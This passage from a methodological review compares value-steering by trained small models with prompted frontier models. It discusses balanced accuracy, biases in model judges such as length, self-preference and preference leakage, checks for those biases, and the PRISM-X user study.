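| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 62.4% | 55.2% | 53.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT on answers | 77.1% | 66.2% | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, RLVR | 81.1% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 76.5% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 49.0% |

The trained 8B model wins both tasks on accuracy, by 4.6 and 6 points, but GPT-4.1 is slightly ahead on balanced accuracy on Value Kaleidoscope. To calculate balanced accuracy, we find the share of questions a model gets right for each recorded answer, then average those shares. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the recorded answer is "support" for 80 of them, "oppose" for 10 and "either" for 10. A model that answers "support" whatever the question has an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of (100 + 0 +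 0) / 3, or 33%. A model that gets 70% of each kind right scores 70% on both measures.

For questions whose recorded answer is "support" or "oppose", the paper reports balanced accuracy of 89.1% for the trained Llama and 81.3% for GPT-4.1. Together with the three-way averages, these figures imply that the trained Llama gets about 37% of the "either" questions right and GPT-4.1 about 54%. Only about 16% of the recorded answers are "either", so a model that rarely chooses it will lose little accuracy.

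GPT-4.1 does not seem to be worse than the trained Llama at telling whether a value leads to support or opposition. Judging by another of the paper's measures, when the recorded answer was "support" or "oppose", GPT-4.1 chose the opposite side about 4% of the time and "either" about 15% of the time. The trained Llama made each of these mistakes about 5% of the time. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's disadvantage on these questions comes from choosing "either" when the dataset records a side.

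The template offered "either" as an option without explaining when it applied, so a prompted model had no way to determine where that line falls in a dataset. The trained Llama, by contrast, learned from up to 174,000 labelled pairs from the same dataset. RLVR rewards anything that makes a match with the recorded answer more likely. That includes using the profile properly, but also learning how often each answer occurs and what the people or programs that labelled the data counted as borderline. The researchers made sure that no situation appeared in both training and test, but the advantage remains because the labelling habits are the same in both.

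Adding a sentence defining "either" and a few labelled examples to the prompt might have closed much of the gap. A simple control for the trained arm is to train another copy with the values shuffled, so that each one is paired with the wrong situation. That copy can still learn how often each answer occurs but not how to use a value, so any gain it shows over the starting model does not come from steering.

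The training still seems to have improved Llama's steering. Compared with the starting model, the trained Llama improved from 66.8% to 89.1% on "support" and "oppose" questions and by about five points on "either" questions. Just changing how often the model gave each answer would not raise all of these scores at once. Some of the improvement may come simply from learning to answer questions, because the paper's settings list the pretrained Llama as the starting point. But RLVR also raised Qwen2.5 7B from 65.5% to 81.3%, and the settings list an instruction-tuned model as its starting point.

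On OpinionQA, the trained model leads on both measures. Its 25-point lead in balanced accuracy is hard to interpret, because survey questions do not share a fixed set of answers. The calculation presumably groups answers by option letter, and a letter like E can be correct only on the few questions with that many options. The template also asked GPT-4.1 to adopt the perspective of a person from the group, although the task was to predict the group's most common answer. Wedgwood and colleagues found that asking for a prediction works better on three of their four models, so GPT-4.1 may well have had the wrong kind of prompt. Meanwhile, the trained model's data included 77,000 labelled pairs from the same collection of surveys.

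Zhang, McKeown and Muresan concede that without labelled data from the same domain, their approach would not improve on Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several language models and needs no new labels. They argue that it makes sense to use labels where they exist because they add so much accuracy, which is reasonable for someone with a large labelled dataset and a fixed task. RLVR also needs relatively little data, matching the other kinds of fine-tuning on Value Kaleidoscope with 10 to 20% of the data. But that is still at least 17,000 labelled pairs, and a developer whose users write their own profiles will have no recorded answers for most of those profiles.

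### Holding out whole sources

A fair comparison needs more than held-out profiles, as the CoSAlign results show. The full training raised the 8B model's score by 0.226 on seen configurations and 0.202 on held-out ones, so almost all of the benefit carried over to new categories of risk. But the held-out configurations came from the same kind of template as the training ones, and the researchers took the test requests from the test portion of a dataset they had also trained on.

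Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues therefore built a second test, CoSApien, with five realistic configurations and 200 requests that specialists wrote by hand. In one configuration, a game studio allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs, a finer distinction than any category in the training data. A human annotator judged 77% of the trained model's answers helpful and allowed, and 8% helpful but disallowed. For an ordinary 8B model prompted with five examples, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. This is good evidence that the training transfers to new kinds of configuration. But they didn't test GPT-4o on CoSApien, so the results can't show whether the small model's lead over a frontier model also transfers.

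Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries, into preference pairs and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 open-ended dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers that describes national cultures along nine dimensions. Training reduced the original model's distance from a country's GLOBE scores by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model that the user was from the country reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%. Giving the original model the country's actual GLOBE scores in a prompt often did no better than using no prompt.

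The last result is surprising because that prompt contained the answer key. The 8B model evidently couldn't turn nine numbers into suitable advice. A stronger model might be able to, but the study did not prompt a frontier model. The other prompt used the wording that did worst for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen in Wedgwood and colleagues' test.

It is unclear how much the training taught the copies about individual countries. The copies kept only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles, so the Indian and Japanese copies were far more alike than India and Japan are. Part of the improvement could come from a shift away from the model's original defaults that happens to suit all five countries. Scoring the Indian copy against Japan's profile, and the Japanese copy against India's, would show how large that part is.

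### Current frontier models in the prompted arm

A November 2026 study uses a new data source and prompted models much closer to the present frontier. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained an open model with tens of billions of parameters on more than 12 million published survey results. Given the national result for a question, the model predicts how the answers of one group, such as women over 65, will differ from it. The prompted models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, received the same input, with and without examples.

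Imam measures error as the percentage of a group's answers that a model puts under the wrong option. If a model predicts 60% "yes" and 40% "no", and the real split is 65 to 35, the error is 5%. The trained model is much smaller than the two Claude models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and was trained on 12 million results. On surveys from the families it had trained on, its error was 6.1%, compared with 6.1 to 6.2% for the Claude models. On questions whose wording did not appear in training, its error was 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so errors can be compared only between models within the same set.

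Imam founded the company that sells the trained model, so the result on new questions goes against his commercial interest, which makes it more believable if anything. He has not disclosed the model's data sources. The task also differs from following a value profile, because the model predicts a group's answers and does not write anything for a user. Still, the result shows that a trained model's standing can change when the questions do.

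Imam's study also shows the value of including a baseline without a language model. On results from surveys carried out after the release of the model he started from, the trained model had an error of 4.6%. A simple rule that assumes each group still differs from the national figure by as much as it did last time had an error of 4.1%. The Claude models did best, with errors of 3.7 to 3.9%.

Other recent wins for small models lack this kind of test. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether a model can work out a user's unstated preferences. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own dataset, scored 53.8% on multiple-choice questions and 56.0% on open-ended ones, while GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% and 46.2%. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that 8B models trained with a reward model that scores answers for the individual user beat 70B models on personalised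 quality, with average ratings above 3.3 out of 5 compared with less than 3.23.

All of these studies compare a smaller trained model with a larger prompted one, and none of them gives the larger model the extra training. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues partly filled in the fourth cell of the table, a larger model with that training, for GPT-4o. It is still empty for the frontier models of 2026.

### Reporting every type of error

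Even with the right models and data, the result of a comparison can depend on which error the experimenter measures. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares a prompted model with two fine-tuned ones on predictions the researchers registered in advance. The prompted model ranked questions by their average answer as well as the fine-tuned models did, with a correlation of 0.71 with the real ranking, against 0.69 and 0.64. Fine-tuning improved the ranking of questions by how much people's answers vary, and both fine-tuned models passed the registered threshold. A prompted model is therefore enough for someone who only needs averages, but finding out where people disagree may require fine-tuning.

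The goals of predicting each person's answer and matching the overall distribution of answers can conflict. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) suggests that such changes can make the distribution less accurate. Suppose 80 out of 100 people agree with a statement. A model that predicts "agree" for everyone is right about 80 people but predicts no disagreement. A model that predicts "agree" for 80 people chosen at random matches the distribution exactly but is right about only 68 people on average. In the study, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent would agree that vaccines are safe. All three models tested were also less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on this question. Reporting results by party reveals this gap, which an average over all respondents would hide. The equivalent for value profiles is to report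 results separately for users with unusual values.

The experimenter should report missing answers in a separate column. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 79.0% of questions under the prediction prompt, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.4, and its narrow lead over GPT-5.4 was calculated only from the questions it answered. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, the researchers left out of the scores the roughly 6 to 10% of responses that did not follow the required format. Leaving them out is harmless if the trained and prompted models fail equally often on the same questions. But training usually teaches a model the expected format, so the experimenter should also report the scores with every unusable answer counted as wrong.

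Margins of error should reflect how many different profiles the test contains, because answers written under the same profile tend to be wrong together. Imam resamples whole questions to calculate his margins for a similar reason: results for different groups on the same question tend to be wrong together. CoSAlign's main test has 3,200 requests but only eight configurations, three of them held out. There are plenty of requests to measure how the models behave under those three configurations, but three is a very small sample for judging how they would handle a new one.

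## How model judges tilt the result

When the trained model and the prompted assistant both write free text, there is no recorded correct answer to compare their answers with, so researchers need another way to decide which fits the profile better. They usually use a model judge, a language model that scores each answer or picks the better of two.

Even a mildly biased judge can reverse a result, because many pairs of answers are about equally good. Imagine a test in which the trained arm clearly wins 30% of pairs and clearly loses 40%, and the other 30% are near-ties. A fair judge would split the near-ties evenly, for a win rate of 30 + 15 = 45%. Suppose the actual judge gets every clear case right but gives the trained arm 80% of the near-ties. The measured win rate is then 30 + 24 = 54%, and the weaker arm appears to have won. In general,

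measured rate = true rate + t (p − 0.5)

where t is the share of near-ties and p is the share of them that the judge gives to the trained arm. In this example, a judge that split the near-ties two to one would already turn 45% into 50%.

### Length

Model judges tend to score longer answers higher, which helps whichever arm writes more. That is often the trained arm, since SFT also teaches a model the length of its training answers. Lee and colleagues found that Janus wrote longer answers on their profile test than Mistral Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo, and that Janus's answers were close in length to the reference answers.

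Janus's results on AlpacaEval 2.0 show how much length can matter. The benchmark has 805 ordinary requests and no profiles. GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the model's answers with a fixed baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
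| Janus 7B | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 14.1% | 22.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 14.7% | 17.1% |

Janus is 12 points ahead of GPT-4-0613 on raw win rate but 3.3 points behind after length control. Both models were compared only with the baseline, not with each other. GPT-4's answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, and length control adds 14.4 points to its score while taking only 0.9 from Janus's. So Janus looked better than GPT-4 on the raw figures mainly because the judge marked GPT-4 down for short answers.

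Controlling for length shrinks Janus's lead over Mistral Instruct only from 13.1 points to 9.8, so length doesn't explain most of it. Lee and colleagues cite the length-controlled leads over Mistral Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo when discussing Janus's wordiness, but they don't mention GPT-4-0613 there.

The correction comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each pair:

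P(judge prefers m) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh( (length of m's answer − length of b's answer) / s ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ )

Here m is the model under test and b is the baseline. The θ terms represent how good each model is overall. The length term depends on φ, which measures how strongly length sways the judge for this pair of models, and on s, the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. In the last term, γₓ is the difficulty of request x, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

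The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted chance of winning over all the requests, with the length term set to zero. Suppose that θₘ − θ_b is −0.8, the length coefficient φ is 1, and the difficulty term is zero. If an answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(−1) = −0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(−1.56), or 17%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.8), or 31%. These values are invented, but GPT-4-0613's win rate rises by about as much when length is controlled.

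Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's raw win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, the win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of models from 0.94 to 0.98. On Chatbot Arena, people enter their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models' answers.

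For value profiles, correcting for length can remove too much. An experienced programmer who wants one bare line of code should get a shorter answer than a learner. If only one arm adjusts its length, the difference in length is partly the steering that the experiment is trying to measure. It is better to apply length control only to profiles that don't mention length or detail, and to report the others separately. People themselves may also prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval originally left length uncontrolled because the human judgements its developers analysed also favoured longer answers.

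### Judges scoring their own answers

If GPT-4 judges between the outputs of a small trained model and a prompted GPT-4, any preference for its own writing helps the prompted GPT-4. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested for this preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using summaries of 2,000 news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each wrote summaries, then chose between their own and another source's without being told who wrote which.

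One experiment found evidence that model judges are biased toward their own summaries, without needing to know which summaries were better. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with an average confidence of 0.6. These add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if the judges were unbiased and had the same standards. In the experiment, the sum was above 1 for each pair of judges.

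GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew as their recognition improved. On one of the two news datasets, swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preferences of both GPT models. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, though the other dataset showed no clear reversal.

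More recent work makes the size of the bias less clear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own output 0.86 points higher than other models' output, Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These raw differences mix bias with quality, since a strong model's answers may deserve higher scores, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounding factors. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a useful control for questions with known answers. It measures self-preference as how much more often a judge votes for its own wrong answer than for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model.

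In the Janus test, GPT-4 Turbo scored Llama 3 70B Instruct slightly above itself, so any bias toward its own answers was too weak to put it first.

### Judges scoring their own students

A judge's preferences can also help the trained model if the judge or a related model wrote the training answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests. They used SFT to train a separate copy of a small pretrained model on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the trained copies against each other.

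Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. For teachers A and B with students a and b,

leakage = ½ [ (W_A(a) − W̄(a)) / W̄(a) + (W_B(b) − W̄(b)) / W̄(b) ]

where W_A(a) is the win rate that teacher A gives to student a, and W̄(a) is the average of the win rates that the two teachers give to that student. If each teacher awards its own student 62% of the contests, each student's average is 50% and the leakage score is 24%.

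That is close to the actual result for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B students. Li and colleagues then varied how the students learned and how closely the judges were related to the teachers.

| Source of the student's training or examples | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| SFT on the judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| SFT on answers from a model that had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
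| SFT on answers from a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| SFT on answers from a more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |
| DPO, with the judge choosing the preferred answer in each pair | 5.2% |
| No training, but four of the judge's answers in the prompt | −2.7% |

Adding worked examples to a prompt produced no leakage (last row), while SFT on the same source produced a lot, so in a comparison of trained and prompted arms this bias is likely to favour only the trained arm. The low DPO figure may understate the bias for Janus, because the teachers in that condition only chose between answers, whereas GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers in every DPO pair for Janus.

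The Janus test combined most of the conditions that made leakage worse. The student was small, it learned by SFT, the questions were largely subjective, and the same version of GPT-4 Turbo was both teacher and judge. We can't convert a 23.6% leakage score into points on the Janus scale, but a small bias would be enough to explain Janus's 0.07-point lead over Llama 3 8B Instruct. The comparison between Janus and its control is safer, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training answers for both.

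Leakage did not appear in every case. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was −0.1% with Mistral 7B and 1.7% with a larger Qwen model. These low scores are only partly reassuring, because the score compares two judges and cannot detect a preference they share.

An experimenter also cannot find leakage by asking the judge whether it recognises its student, because the judges did about as well as guessing, or worse. But the teachers had left detectable traces in the students' writing, since a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style while keeping the content. This cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini.

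### References and rubrics

In the Janus test, the prompt for the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, did not include the profile. The judge could therefore assess fit to the profile only through the reference answers and rubrics, which the same model had written earlier. About a quarter of the references missed the profile, and in those cases an answer that followed the profile could lose marks for differing from the reference. This helps the trained model, which learned from answers produced in the same way as the references.

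Rubrics can also add to the advantage of long answers, even when they are based on material written by experts. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) uses model judges to mark answers to business-school cases against checklists drawn from instructors' solutions. The researchers warn that such marking generally doesn't check for false or unsupported statements outside the checklist. A long answer therefore has more chances to meet each item and loses no marks for errors elsewhere.

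### Answer order

When a judge compares two answers, its choice can depend on which one comes first. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the order reversed GPT-4's verdict in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. Those models are old, so an experimenter should measure the rate for the judge being used.

Randomising the order of the answers keeps order bias from favouring either arm. If the trained model's answer always comes first, the bias always favours the same arm. Scoring answers one at a time, as in the Janus test, avoids the problem.

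### Mentioning the profile and following it

A model judge that scores answers for personalisation may reward one that opens with "Since you value tradition" and then gives the same advice anyone would get. The scoring model that Lee and colleagues trained similarly rewarded paraphrases of the system message.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared human and model ratings of personalised answers, using facts from real users' past conversations. Three annotators decided which facts were relevant to each request. Five models then wrote one generic answer and one that used the relevant facts, and both the annotators and the models rated the personalised answer against the generic one. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones. Every model judge gave the personalised answers higher ratings than the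 annotators did.

The researchers also compared the ratings of personalised answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user with those that didn't. The annotators' ratings differed by only 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Several open-weight judges rated answers with a mention noticeably higher. GPT-5.4 was close to the annotators, with a difference of −0.07, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such answers 0.39 points lower, so switching to a judge from a different model family can reverse the bias instead of removing it.

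Across only five models, those that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This suggests another route for leakage. If the same model writes the training answers and judges the test, the trained model may learn to mention the profile at about the rate that judge scores highest. A different judge could instead favor a prompted model that repeats its instructions.

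Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told Qwen3.5 27B to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge scored its answers 1.78 out of 10 for personalisation, compared with 0.81 for ordinary answers. Both scores are very low, but the instruction alone more than doubled the score.

### Judging on behalf of someone else

Even a judge with none of these biases has to guess what a described user would like. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 a description of a person and two responses, asked which response the person preferred, and compared its answers with what people had chosen. Random guessing would be right half the time.

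- On PRISM, which contains feedback on models' answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, GPT-4 was right 72.8% of the time.
- On the opinion survey OpinionQA, it was right 63.5% of the time.
- On people's reactions to distressing news articles, it was right 59.1% of the time.
- On Reddit posts chosen because they give away facts about their authors, it was right 94.6% of the time.

The Reddit figure is so high because the judge only has to match the description to the response that openly reflects it. A judge would look just as reliable on a test built from profiles and answers that echo them.

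The PRISM figure is also less impressive than it seems. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with only the least informative item from each person's description. Their counts add up to 723 correct answers out of 995 for GPT-4 with that one item and 720 out of 991 with the full description, or about 73% both times. GPT-4 must have got most of its correct answers by choosing the response that people in general would like. On OpinionQA, the full description did raise accuracy, from about 59% to 63%. A judge that mostly rewards general quality favours the stronger writer, and when a small trained model is compared with a large prompted one, the stronger writer is usually the prompted model.

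GPT-4's certainty ratings helped separate correct predictions from wrong ones. On OpinionQA, it was right 80.4% of the time when its rating was 80 or more out of 100, but only 480 of 3,015 cases had ratings that high. An experimenter who kept only those cases would be testing on the users who are easiest to predict.

Human judges had the same difficulty. On 300 OpinionQA cases, a majority vote of three outsiders was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3%. The descriptions probably didn't contain enough information for either to do much better.

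The effect of describing a user to a judge varies greatly with the task. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), giving judges a persona barely changed how most of them rated the relevance of search results, and did not consistently bring them closer to human ratings. But Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, found large changes when judges compared answers to coding problems. The original prompts said nothing about the user. With them, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 91% of comparisons when the judges took the perspective of an advanced programmer, and in 3% when they took a beginner's. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to suit the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 77%.

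GPT-5.1 scored poorly on answers for the beginner when only the judges were told who the user was. A test of steerability therefore needs to give both models all the information about the user that the judge gets. Otherwise, a model can score well just because its default behaviour happens to suit that user.

### The case for using judges

Despite these problems, model judges make possible experiments that would be impractical with human raters. Fully scoring a model in the Janus test required 3,684 ratings (921 × 4), and Lee and colleagues report that evaluation took about 40 minutes. The human comparison took nine people two hours each and produced only 945 judgements.

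Judges also tend to rank models sensibly when the models differ widely in quality. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. Claude and Mistral each ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves. The win rates were much less stable, with GPT-4-0613 scoring 30.2% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 20.5% with Claude and 34.3% with Mistral. Changing the judge can move a score by about 14 points, so a gap of three or four points between a trained and a prompted arm needs stronger evidence.

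Several studies report close agreement between model judges and people on personalised answers. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a judge agreed with the human majority on 90.14% of 419 pairs. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two annotators rated how badly answers overused personal information. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

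Other results are weaker. *Puda* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of how well answers matched a user's preferences and the average ratings of eight people. The best judge in the study by Zhang, Liu and August reached about 0.37, but the correlation between the study's own annotators was only 0.325. The inflated ratings are stronger evidence against the judges than the low correlation.

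Much of this spread is probably due to differences in what the humans were asked to do. The two annotators who agreed closely with GPT-4.1 followed the same written guidelines as the judge, whereas Zhang, Liu and August asked people which answer they preferred. Model judges seem to be good at applying an explicit standard, but that standard may not capture what a user wants.

### Checks to run

An experimenter can detect most of these biases with five checks, but each one leaves something out.

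A second judge can help detect self-preference or leakage if its model family is unrelated to both the model in the prompted arm and the model that wrote the training answers. If the trained arm's lead disappears with this judge, one of those problems is a likely cause. If the lead remains, the two judges may still share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a bias of this kind, shared by model judges but not by humans, and warns that adding more judges doesn't remove it. It can also be hard to tell which models are unrelated, because developers rarely disclose all their training data.

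Judging every pair in both orders cancels any advantage from position. The share of verdicts that flip gives a rough estimate of how many pairs are near-ties for that judge, and counting each flipped pair as a tie stops position from deciding it. However, a judge that prefers long answers or its own student models will often do so in both orders, and this consistency makes its biased verdicts look more trustworthy.

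It helps to control for length, because the regression shows how much of a lead depends on one arm writing more. Dubois and colleagues note that the same method can handle other measurable features, such as lists. It can't correct for a feature nobody has measured. It can also score short answers too highly. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9% under a simple version of the correction. A safeguard in the final version reduced this to 12.2%, still far too high for such answers.

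Judge each answer under the wrong profile as well as the right one. Suppose a model writes one answer for the learner and another for the programmer. The judge scores both answers under both profiles, and we calculate

steering = ½ [ (learner's answer under learner's profile − learner's answer under programmer's profile) + (programmer's answer under programmer's profile − programmer's answer under learner's profile) ]

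A model that writes the same polished answer for everyone might score 4.4 in all four cases, which gives it a steering score of 0. A model that scores 4.0 under the right profile and 3.2 under the wrong one has a steering score of 0.8, despite its lower marks. Anything that raises the judge's scores equally under both profiles cancels out.

Spohn and colleagues prove a stronger version of this for their benchmark. They randomly decide which writing style each kind of user prefers, so that every style is as likely to earn points as to lose them. A model that ignores the user then has an expected score of zero, whatever the judge's biases. In practice, their two models without personalisation won almost exactly as often as they lost. When the researchers put the user's main style preference in the system message, the larger model won 2.88 times as often as it lost.

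The wrong-profile check still rewards answers for mentioning the profile, because "Since you are new to Python" will score well under the learner's profile and badly under the programmer's. Spohn and colleagues avoid this by having the judge rate one narrow quality at a time, such as how elaborate an answer is, and applying the user's preferences afterwards. An experimenter can do the same with a value profile, or delete phrases that mention the profile before judging. The wrong-profile check also measures only steering, so the experimenter still needs an ordinary comparison to find which arm gives better answers.

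One way to check a judge is to have people label a sample of the pairs without seeing its verdicts. Patel and colleagues went further and had annotators write their own rubrics and grade answers before they saw any automated rubric or score. Agreement between the judge and people is usually reported as a single percentage, but *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a single accuracy figure can hide a judge's particular biases. Suppose people prefer the trained arm in 100 pairs and the prompted arm in another 100, and the judge disagrees with them on 10 of the first 100 and 25 of the second. The judge agrees with people on 82.5% of pairs, but it gives the trained arm a win rate of 57.5% where people gave it 50%.

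The experimenter should therefore report the two overturn rates separately. In this example they differ by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so 200 labels can reveal only a large bias. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) sensibly combines 100 human-scored answers with 2,000 scored by a judge from another model family. It reports that the judges' scores were significantly correlated, but the size of a correlation matters more than its significance. With 2,000 answers, even a correlation of 0.06 would be significant at the threshold the researchers used.

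Human labels can also help to correct a judge. Li and colleagues found a 17.8-point difference in GPT-4's overturn rates when one of the two answers came from a model trained on its output, in favour of the models trained that way. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of data reduced the difference to 7.3 points, while changing the judge's prompt or paraphrasing the answers slightly increased it.

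If outsiders label the sample, they too are guessing what the user would want, and on OpinionQA outsiders guessed no better than GPT-4. A model judge can agree with them perfectly and still be wrong about the user, and we can detect that mistake only by comparing the judge's answers with the user's own choices.

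## Testing with the users themselves: the PRISM-X experiment

PRISM-X, an experiment published in May 2026, removes the guesswork about what another person would want, because the people who supplied the preferences also judged the answers. In late 2023, 1,500 people filled in a survey for the PRISM dataset, which asked how they wanted an AI model to behave, and 1,396 of them also talked to language models and rated the answers. In September 2025, 530 of the participants, born in 52 countries, came back to compare four models without knowing which was which:

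- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a system message that said nothing about the user.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after DPO training on the PRISM participants' preferences, all mixed together.
- The personalised model had similar training, but also learned a small set of numbers for each participant.
- The prompted model was a Llama without this training, with a description of the participant in its system message.

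The researchers varied the prompted model's size (8B or 70B) and the description of the participant in its prompt. One version contained only demographic facts, such as age and education. The other added what the participant had written in 2023 and a GPT-4o summary of the participant's past choices.

Each participant went through four rounds: one on a topic of their choice and one each on emotional wellbeing, values and a controversial subject. They wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each model and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models for two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and bid for a weekly subscription to each.

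### How the personalised model learns about a user

The training method, personalised DPO, extends the ordinary DPO loss. For one recorded choice by user u, the loss is

α ℓ(u) + (1 − α) ℓ(0)

where

ℓ(v) = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x, v) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x, v) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

As in ordinary DPO, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. x is the conversation so far, and β is 0.5.

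The new element is v, a set of ten vectors that the system feeds to the model along with the text. They have the same form as the model's internal representation of words but don't correspond to any words. The set is the user's own in ℓ(u) and a generic one shared by everyone in ℓ(0). The constant α divides the weight between the two terms, and the researchers set it to 0.5, so both count equally. The generic term lets the model serve someone whose preferences it has never seen.

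Suppose two users see the same pair of answers and make opposite choices. Let m be the expression in square brackets, with the first user's favourite always as y⁺. With the generic vectors, m is the same for both users. One user's choice pushes it up and the other's pushes it down, so the best compromise is m = 0, where each choice has a loss of 0.69. With the users' own vectors, m can reach 4 for the first user and −4 for the second, and each loss falls to 0.13. Fitting tastes that everyone shares reduces both terms, but fitting a disagreement reduces only ℓ(u).

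Most participants rated too few answers for the model to learn ten vectors for each person from scratch. Instead, it learns ten shared sets of vectors, one for each cluster of users, and mixes them to build each person's vectors.

PRISM-X never gives its personalised model a value profile. It tests storing information about users in the model's weights instead, so it can't show whether training makes a model better at following a profile.

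### What people chose

| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly bid, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

All three measures put the models in the same order. Based on the full rankings after the conversations, the personalised model would beat the prompted one in 65% of direct comparisons and the generic one in 59%. The average bid was $2.96, though the researchers had no subscriptions to sell and told participants so afterwards. The trained models' lead was about as large in the round on emotional wellbeing, a subject the training data did not cover.

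Participants' behaviour during the chats was less clear-cut. They were slightly more likely to write to the personalised model first, and they sent it slightly more text. But for a given person and topic, the best model by these measures matched the best model by ratings, rankings and bids only 30 to 39% of the time. Ratings and bids agreed 72% of the time.

Pooled training accounts for most of the gain: 4.3 of the 5.8 rating points and about two-thirds of the increase in first choices. The other 1.5 points, the apparent benefit of learning about the individual, depend on how the analysis treats technical failures. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. A failure on the first turn lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these errors. Excluding every participant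 who saw one instead shrinks the personalised model's lead over the pooled model from 1.5 points to 0.4, although its lead in first choices stays similar.

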